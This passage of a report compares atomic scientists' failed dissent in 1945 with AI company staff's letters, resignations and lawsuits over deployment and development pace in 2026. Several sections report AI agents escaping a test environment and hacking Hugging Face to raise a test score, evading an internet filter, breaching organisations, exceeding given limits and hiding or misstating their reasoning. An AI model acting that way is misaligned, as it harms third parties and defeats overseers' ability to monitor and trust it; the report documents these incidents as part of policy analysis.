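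For about eleven months, from then until the test of 16 July 1945, the government could not easily have replaced the people working on implosion. But they could have held up only one of the two types of bomb. According to Ord, the uranium bomb was relatively easy to design, and by the end of the war the plants were producing enough uranium for one bomb every two months. If the implosion groups had stopped work early in 1945, the Army could still have bombed Hiroshima in August, but it might not have had another bomb until about October. A walkout that included the people preparing the uranium bomb might have delayed the first attack too.

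The scientists who most wanted to prevent the attack mostly worked in the wrong place to do so. A walkout at the Met Lab in June 1945 would have embarrassed Groves but done little to delay the bomb, which people at Los Alamos were finishing. Officials preferred to avoid even that risk, judging by the Interim Committee's decision to postpone dismissals.

Some people at Los Alamos did discuss stopping. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson described a meeting he called between about January and April 1945. He put up notices for a discussion of the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that security officers would make trouble, but Wilson went ahead, and about twenty people came to the cyclotron building. They asked why they were still making a bomb when the war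 in Europe was practically won.

Oppenheimer came too and, according to Wilson, dominated the discussion. He pointed out that governments were about to meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. He argued that if they did so without knowing about atomic bombs, they would be planning peace for a world that no longer existed. Many of the scientists also suspected that the Army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it first. By the end they generally agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it so that governments could make "a true peace".

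Wilson later called this a "rationalization". The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and nobody tested a bomb until July, so the bomb came too late for the purpose they had given it. Wilson did not mention anybody proposing conditions for continuing, such as a promise that the first use would be a demonstration. His dates are vague and he was remembering the meeting 37 years later, but his account suggests that people carried on less from fear of Groves than because Oppenheimer had given them a reason to believe that finishing the bomb would help prevent future wars.

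To refuse to work, dozens of people at a closed site would have had to act together, and most of them did not know that Rotblat had already left in protest. Still, for most of a year some of the scientists could have threatened to withhold their work, and there is no record of anyone doing so to bargain over the bomb's use.

### Must one be the decision-maker?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis drew a much broader lesson in their report on Szilard, Bohr and their colleagues. They concluded that only the people who make a decision can reliably affect it. Szilard and Bohr had fame, relevant knowledge, good arguments and meetings with powerful people, and officials ignored them anyway. Burja and Lerangis accept that someone who understands how a government works has a better chance, but that person still depends on the judgement of whoever holds power, which can be capricious.

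The scientists had little say partly because they were not the decision-makers, but that doesn't fully explain it. Bohr is the best example in favor of this explanation, since he got further than any other dissenter and lost to an agreement that two leaders made in private. But other people shaped decisions that were not formally theirs. Byrnes was a private citizen when he proposed the Interim Committee's recommendation, though he was also Truman's representative. Stimson needed Truman's support to spare Kyoto. Wellerstein told Grace that Bush, who wasn't the president, was probably the most important single person in getting the Manhattan Project started. If all of these people count as decision-makers because they had influence, the explanation becomes true by definition. Decision-makers also did not always have control. Truman had the authority to prevent the attack on Nagasaki but may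 not have known that it was coming so soon.

Haydn Belfield, who has compared the Manhattan Project with later arms races, agrees with much of Burja and Lerangis's account of 1945 but objects that one case cannot support a rule about all decisions. He points to the researchers who influenced nuclear and biological arms control in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Many had attended a joint Harvard–MIT seminar, and some later joined the government and contributed to the first American–Soviet nuclear arms agreements in 1972. One of his examples, Henry Kissinger, partly supports Burja and Lerangis because he became national security adviser. The biologist Matthew Meselson is a better counterexample because he argued against biological weapons without holding comparable office.

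Belfield also thinks the scientists gave up their power too easily in 1945, and that leaving, or threatening to leave, can influence a project. He notes that Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, lost, and continued to take part. Byers doubts that Franck's group ever expected to change the outcome, which may help to explain why they wrote reports instead of bargaining. But Belfield's criticism applies less well to Oppenheimer and Compton, who used their influence for a policy they believed in when they supported the attack, and to Szilard, who had very little power to give up.

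Histories of science advice suggest why scientists could influence later decisions without controlling them. In 1962 Robert Gilpin divided American scientists into three schools on nuclear policy: control, finite containment and infinite containment. *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, traces the control school to the Franck Report. Dissent therefore continued after 1945, but scientists also kept disagreeing with one another, and a president could usually find an adviser who already shared his views. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that Szilard had considerable indirect influence on arms control. Szilard was among the first to oppose missile defences, for example, and his ideas reached policy through people closer to the government.

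The scientists' first success came sooner. After the war, the War Department backed a bill that many of them thought gave the military too much control over atomic energy. Arneson recalled that its sponsors held a single day of hearings. Scientists, Szilard among them, campaigned in the press and in Congress, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. Groves was so annoyed that he wondered whether Szilard had written the law. FAS's *President's Message* counts the civilian commission as a notable success but says that the scientists did not achieve their goal of international control.

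This campaign came less than a year after the petition. By then secrecy had eased, and the scientists could appeal to hundreds of elected politicians, some of whom were already suspicious of the Army. International control, by contrast, needed Stalin's agreement, which no campaign in Washington could secure.

### The explanations in order of importance

1. Officials wanted something else. Stimson had several proposals for a warning or demonstration in writing, some of them from his own colleagues. A change in his aims and Truman's could have altered the attack even if nothing else had changed.
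2. The dissenters had nothing to withhold. A refusal to work was the only thing that might have changed events without persuading a single official, though its likeliest effect was to delay the second bomb. The scientists who could have done this were at Los Alamos, and most of them did not want to.
3. Secrecy and the chain of command blocked them. Delivering the petition would have achieved little, but the campaign of 1946 shows how much more the scientists could do when they could find allies openly. This ranks below the first two because officials had heard the main proposals anyway.
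4. They disagreed, and the best-placed among them favoured use. A united panel would have forced Stimson to explain himself, and unity at Los Alamos would have made a walkout possible. Byrnes and Truman could still have rejected the panel's advice.
5. They came too late. Being early did not help Bohr. Lateness mattered most because whatever bargaining power the scientists had was nearly gone by July 1945.
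6. They relied on individuals. Roosevelt's death cost Szilard a hearing, but Roosevelt had already shown Bohr how little a hearing might be worth.
7. They conceded that use was outside their competence. This made it easier for officials to dismiss them, but Roosevelt and Bush had decided to keep them out of policy almost four years earlier.

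## What have AI researchers won and lost over deployment?

Staff at AI companies have twice made their employers reverse a major decision. In 2018 Google's employees got the company to give up a military contract, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees used a letter to get their chief executive back. Google later dropped a promise its staff had won, and the OpenAI letter had nothing to do with how AI was used. In 2026 employees collected more than 2,000 signatures on two letters, one about military use and one about the pace of development, but they have got little of what they asked for. AI companies paused training several times that year, mostly because their systems had broken into other organisations' computers or failed safety tests.

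### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google's staff learned in early 2018 that the company was helping, about 4,000 of them signed a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Around a dozen employees resigned. Google's competitors were eager to hire AI specialists, so the threat of further departures was credible. The contract was also small, worth about $9 million to Google according to leaked emails.

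On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the next year. A week later, in *AI at Google*, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, so the staff won only part of the ban they wanted.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including its weapons pledge, which had lasted six years and eight months. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments support national security. The pledge was only company policy, so Google's management could rewrite it without anyone else's consent.

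### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff had much more leverage in November 2023. On the 17th the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 people eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss him. If they had left, the company would have had almost no staff. Within about two days of the letter, the board agreed to the return of Altman, who still runs the company, and most of its members stepped down.

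The employees' threat to leave worked because nearly all of them joined in, they had somewhere to go, and the board could meet their demands at once. Many also had a financial reason to sign, since OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a high price. But they made no demands about how OpenAI should use or release its systems, and they may have made restraint harder by defeating a board whose formal duty was to put the company's mission above its profits. However, the board never said it had dismissed Altman over safety, and the interim chief executive denied that any specific disagreement about safety was the reason.

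### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

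The signers could withhold very little, and several had already left. But bad publicity had worked two weeks earlier, when OpenAI released most former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after the news site Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had earned.

California later turned part of the request into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act gives no general right to tell the press. A Senate bill of May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed wider protection nationwide.

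The federal government has mostly moved away from regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to block state AI rules. The order cannot by itself repeal California's act, but it shows the administration is unlikely to extend such protections.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations (HCAMag, *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop either condition.

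On 26 February employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use the companies' models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (quoted in Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and by 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits. Google had already promised its employees part of this in its 2018 principles.

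The joint refusal the signers demanded might have forced the Pentagon to compromise, because it could do without Anthropic only if another leading developer accepted its terms. But the decision to refuse belonged to the companies' leaders, and the signers did not threaten in their letter to stop work.

Altman at first seemed to agree with the signers. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to enforce its limits by monitoring how the military used its models, giving some of its researchers security clearances, and keeping the models in the cloud instead of inside weapons. Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising The Atlantic, writes that he had been negotiating it while publicly supporting the limits.

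Altman said the agreement contained both principles, so OpenAI did not openly accept the uses its staff objected to. But outsiders cannot check how the military uses a model in classified work. The deal also removed the pressure that a joint refusal would have put on the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left the company because of the controversy. Other employees of Anthropic's rivals filed a court brief supporting it.

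### Anthropic in court

On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The government could then bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, as well as refusing to buy it. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
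| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful; permanent injunction | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Ruling on free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The judges in Washington relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting, and the court found that fear reasonable. The court did not say that Anthropic was hostile, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious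 intent.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court still upheld the designation because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm objects that almost any supplier can influence its product in some way, and asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply chain risk.

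If the ruling in Washington stands, a company may still criticise the government, but the government can exclude it from defence work for insisting on limits to deployment. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies had traditionally associated this power with hostile or compromised suppliers. A company usually needs contract terms to have a say over deployment, and the ruling makes those terms riskier to ask for.

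Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation that the California court struck down has not been reinstated, but the other remains in force.

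Anthropic has kept its two conditions and lost most of its military business. Amodei and his colleagues could make that choice because they manage the company and could withhold its technology, a power the employees of Google and OpenAI did not have at theirs.

### Pacing the Frontier

The other large letter of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July), was about how fast companies develop AI. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that the systems might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. It said that competitive pressure was too strong for any company or country to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

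The signers asked for the means to slow AI development later. Deseret News (2026) misread this as a demand to slow development until humans can control the models. Some signers did want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, of which 267, or 24 per cent, are anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By August the total had reached 1,376. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate of how much of each company's staff had signed by the first evening:

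| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough, but they are far below the nine in ten OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023. But the signers included unusually senior people, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

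OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already called, on 4 June, for a coordinated pause mechanism. The statement is therefore hard to treat as staff putting pressure on their employers. Employees and executives were mostly asking the government for the same thing, and a company could endorse the request without changing what it was doing.

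The cautious wording probably helped attract those names. thezvi praises the organisers for asking only for preparation and letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the statement "softpedaling". He objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or AI replacing humanity. Both are right about the wording, but they disagree about whether a vague request from many insiders is worth more than a blunt one from fewer. The government has so far not granted even the vague request, so its response does not settle the disagreement.

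On 29 September Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of supervision: internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, and none of the four layers is a tool for slowing development across the industry. In October, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, argued that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. But he also said the government would want to verify companies' safety claims itself, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. The statement's signers may therefore get some of the oversight it mentioned without the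 tools they requested.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned in early September and called for a pause in development. Within days Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with its main message. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match that.

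The timing is only weak evidence that Coxon's resignation influenced the two chief executives, because Amodei had already signed the July statement and Altman had told reporters that month that he had discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials. Coxon probably did more to increase public attention than to change anyone's mind. Neither executive agreed to the general pause that Coxon wanted.

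David Robinson, who had helped lead safety work at OpenAI, also resigned. In October he told the Los Angeles Times that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that he expected serious safety problems soon. The newspaper does not say that he left in protest, so his resignation should not count as a protest.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that investigated the most serious AI security incident of the year. In that incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, the company's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get a better score on a test.

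Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

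OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement, in which OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had good reason. But both accounts concern what the researchers shared, and at least two of the researchers understood the problem to be contact with outside safety groups. Even if OpenAI was right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an outside investigator. California's whistleblower law may not help them much, because it covers reports to government authorities and managers and does not list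 evaluators such as METR.

After their dismissal, the three researchers asked OpenAI's safety committees to keep the promise about outside evaluators and to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. OpenAI stood by the dismissals, but said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry should commit to monitoring. Once the contracts are public, it will be easier to judge whether the assessors have enough access to be effective.

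### What caused the pauses

AI companies stopped or delayed some of their own work four times in August and September 2026:

- **18 August:** OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra* it later reported that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- **31 August:** Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had earlier disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.
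- **By 25 September:** OpenAI paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Press Trust of India attributed this to an agent that had got around an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.
- **28 September:** Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

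All four followed an incident or a failed test, and executives made the decisions. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The July statement did not include a request for a pause, so it is unlikely to have been the cause. Coxon did ask for one, but OpenAI's first pause came before he resigned, and OpenAI had a more immediate reason for the later one.

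Staff may have argued privately for these pauses inside the companies. They also contributed through their ordinary work. Staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra and reported the results, and Korbak helped METR find out how many agents had joined the attack. Safety researchers had more visible influence on deployment when they supplied evidence that a system was unsafe than when they signed letters.

The incidents also influenced politicians. Lawmakers behind three state laws called the agents' cheating and hacking a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, opened an investigation into several AI companies.

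### Demands and results

| Attempt | Demand | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signatures, a dozen resignations | Google left Maven and banned weapons work, then dropped the ban in 2025 |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of 770 staff threatened to leave | Altman returned within days and still runs OpenAI |
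| Right to warn, 2024 | Safe ways to report risks | 13 signatures and publicity | California protects some safety staff |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 900 signatures by 10 March | OpenAI made its own deal, saying it kept the limits |
| Anthropic's contract, 2026 | The same two limits | The company refused the Pentagon's terms | One win and one loss in court; rehearing request pending on 20 November |
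| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | International tools to pace AI development | 1,376 signatures by August, company endorsements | A voluntary accord without such tools |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Pause development | Leaving and speaking publicly | Chief executives backed pacing but no general pause |
| Dismissed researchers' letter, 2026 | Keep outside evaluators and the ability to monitor models | Publicity after they lost their jobs | OpenAI accepted both aims and stood by the dismissals |

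## How far does the comparison with 1945 hold for AI?

Top AI researchers have more leverage over their employers than most atomic scientists had over the Army, because they are scarce, can leave for a competitor and can complain in public. But researchers who refuse to work on a technology at one company do little to stop it if several companies are building it, and AI may soon do much of the researchers' work. The government can also shut out a company that insists on limits. The events of 1945 are therefore more useful for understanding where leverage comes from than for predicting how disputes over AI will end.

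| Condition | Atomic scientists in 1945 | AI researchers in 2026 | Leverage of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The government | Mostly private companies | More |
| Secrecy | Military secrecy backed by criminal law | Company secrets, but open debate about the risks | More |
| Leaving for a rival | No other American project | Several companies compete for them | More over an employer, little over the technology |
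| Replacement | Very hard at Los Alamos until July | Very hard for a small elite | More for that elite, for now |
| Agreement | Agreed on the physics, split over use | Split over the danger and over what to do | Less |
| Experts in charge | None | Several | More for executives, not always for staff |
| Form of use | Two attacks, three days apart | Many releases, some of which a company can withdraw | More |

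### Ownership and secrecy

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the atomic bomb project and AI development polar opposites, because the US government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. Atomic scientists who objected had to persuade officials who were fighting a war, whereas AI researchers have to persuade employers that need customers, investors and recruits. AI researchers can also appeal to legislators, courts and journalists.

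Private ownership also gives people a financial reason to keep developing AI. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its founders and employees held $433 billion after the first day's trading. People with that much money can afford to resign, but they lose some of it if caution lowers the share price. Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares at once for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving AI, but others may not feel the same way.

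Secrecy around AI is much looser than it was around the bomb in 1945, when nobody at the Met Lab could have published a warning about its dangers. In September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

But outsiders still can't check much of what they hear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer thought their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Both companies have debated keeping future models for internal use. If they did, the public would know little about the systems that worried the staff most, and the situation would be closer to 1945.

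### Scarcity and the freedom to leave

An atomic scientist who disagreed with the Army could leave the project, as Rotblat did, but had no competing project to join. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the best researchers and have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that one OpenAI investor said chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

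Curi gives some evidence that this works. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Employees claimed some credit for its new attitude to regulation. OpenAI said its policies depended mainly on what it saw in its own technology, and Curi notes that political opposition to AI was growing anyway. The researchers probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

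Being hard to replace protects only some AI researchers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time, so it evidently thought it could do without them. Companies find it hardest to lose the people who make models more capable, and those people may not be the ones who object. The Chicago dissenters had the same problem in 1945, because they were not the scientists the bomb project most needed.

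### Experts who disagree and experts in charge

Physicists in 1945 agreed on how a chain reaction worked and argued about how a demonstration would affect the Japanese government, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger itself. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* reports Hubinger's estimate alongside one from Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who put the chance of everyone dying because of superintelligence at about 50 per cent. Both had chosen to speak up, so their estimates don't show what the typical researcher thinks.

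Mills found the same division over remedies. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. An executive who wants to go ahead can therefore find a qualified person who agrees, as Stimson could in 1945.

Some of today's experts are executives and can make decisions themselves. Dario Amodei, a former researcher, could refuse the Pentagon's terms, whereas Oppenheimer could only have advised Stimson to refuse. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In both cases, one person can make a decision that affects millions.

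In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic version of a newspaper column, the historian Adam Tooze points out that the main actors in AI today are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, not scientists or officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about existential risk, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their lead.

A draft federal law that Anthropic circulated gives some support to that suspicion. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the government could stop a company training a model only if the commerce secretary personally approved the case and a court in Washington accepted it. An order to stop would expire after 45 days, and the draft would also bar states from halting a dangerous model. Anthropic may have wanted to prevent careless or political shutdowns, but the draft would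 leave the power to stop mostly with the companies.

### Many releases instead of two attacks

An AI company can offer a model to a few customers, restrict what it does or withdraw it, so its staff have repeated chances to act on new evidence. Truman had one such chance, in the three days between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he may not have realized he had it.

Companies can't reverse everything, though. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot recall the copies. Models can also do harm before any release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff who wait for a release decision before objecting may therefore be too late.

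### Competition between companies

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better by cooperating but any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

Competition between AI companies makes a refusal by staff less effective. If researchers at the leading company permanently block a new system and the nearest rival is three months behind, the world gets a similar system three months later, from a company whose staff may be less careful. The delay could still be useful if a government was about to act. In the summer of 1945, nobody else was close to finishing a bomb, so a strike at Los Alamos would have had a larger effect, though it would have been much harder to organise.

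Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that researchers organise across companies. Its example is a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build it before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If both groups agreed to refuse to build it, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first.

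US law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Employees who strike over a safety issue unrelated to their work lose the protection against dismissal, but Astral Codex Ten argues that companies could not easily replace them. It admits that an agreement between staff at two companies might be legally borderline, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the system. Nobody has yet tried such a strike, but employees of rival companies have already signed joint letters. In 1945 the Army would not have allowed scientists at different laboratories to do this freely.

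### When AI does the researchers' work

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. The figure is self-reported, and it does not measure how much of the research Claude does. Researchers may spend most of their time deciding what to build, designing experiments and judging the results.

Automation could still weaken a strike. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and AI now does 80 per cent of that work. AI has taken over 32 per cent of their total work (0.4 × 0.8), so 680 people could do what 1,000 did before. If 300 people walked out, the remaining 700 could keep up the old pace. The 40 per cent is invented, and this rough calculation ignores the time spent checking the code.

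A company that lost researchers would still suffer, because its rivals would have kept all their staff and automation would have sped them up too. Automation would remove the researchers' leverage only gradually, unless AI systems learned to build their successors with little human help. Anthropic has warned that they may be approaching that point. Astral Codex Ten says researchers could start to become obsolete as soon as 2027 and urges them to organise before then, though an advocate of organising has a reason to stress urgency.

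Automation might make some safety researchers harder to replace. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it, and a cautious company would need more researchers who could detect this. But safety staff will benefit only if their managers or the law insist on checks, because a careless company could dismiss them and carry on.

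### When the government wants the technology

The Pentagon needs a supplier for AI, whereas the Army did not need a company's permission to use the bomb in 1945. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the Pentagon told Anthropic it would not let private vendors decide how it used their products. Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

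Good safety reasons do not protect a company from exclusion. When the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

So far the government has excluded Anthropic without forcing it to build anything. The company could withstand this because it had many other customers, whereas the atomic scientists were making a product with only one possible buyer. But if another supplier accepts the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's researchers have no say over what that supplier's model does. Classified work would also recreate some of the conditions of 1945, because researchers with security clearances could learn how the military was using a model but would be less free to tell anyone.

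### What others have drawn from the comparison

In his 2022 report, Ord advised readers to treat the history of the bomb as an account of someone else's journey through a nearby land, "not as a map". He hoped that several differences from 1945 would prevent an arms race, including that the world was not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies were not weapons. That hope looks weaker now that AI companies' own staff complain of intense competitive pressure. Ord concluded that the atomic scientists had shown great foresight and had some notable successes, but that it wasn't obvious they had done good overall.

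*Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, August 2026) compares the alarm among AI researchers with that of the atomic scientists. Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, thinks the atomic scientists "felt impotent" to limit what they had made. That describes Szilard's experience well, but Oppenheimer and Compton had Stimson's attention and advised him to use the bomb. Common Dreams draws the opposite lesson, that scientists had considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. This is truer of the scientists at Los Alamos than of those in Chicago.

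The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February discussion among more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They found the comparison "informative and incomplete". They argued that the US government cannot control AI through central secrecy or direct command because it is not the technology's main builder. The report proposes regular channels through which developers, officials and outside experts can exchange information and report incidents. Much of it concerns AI in nuclear forces, so it has little on how employees might influence their own company.

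### The case against nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of such comparisons argue that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also software, which inspectors cannot find as easily as uranium, and private companies lead its development. It changes quickly and unpredictably, and people agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

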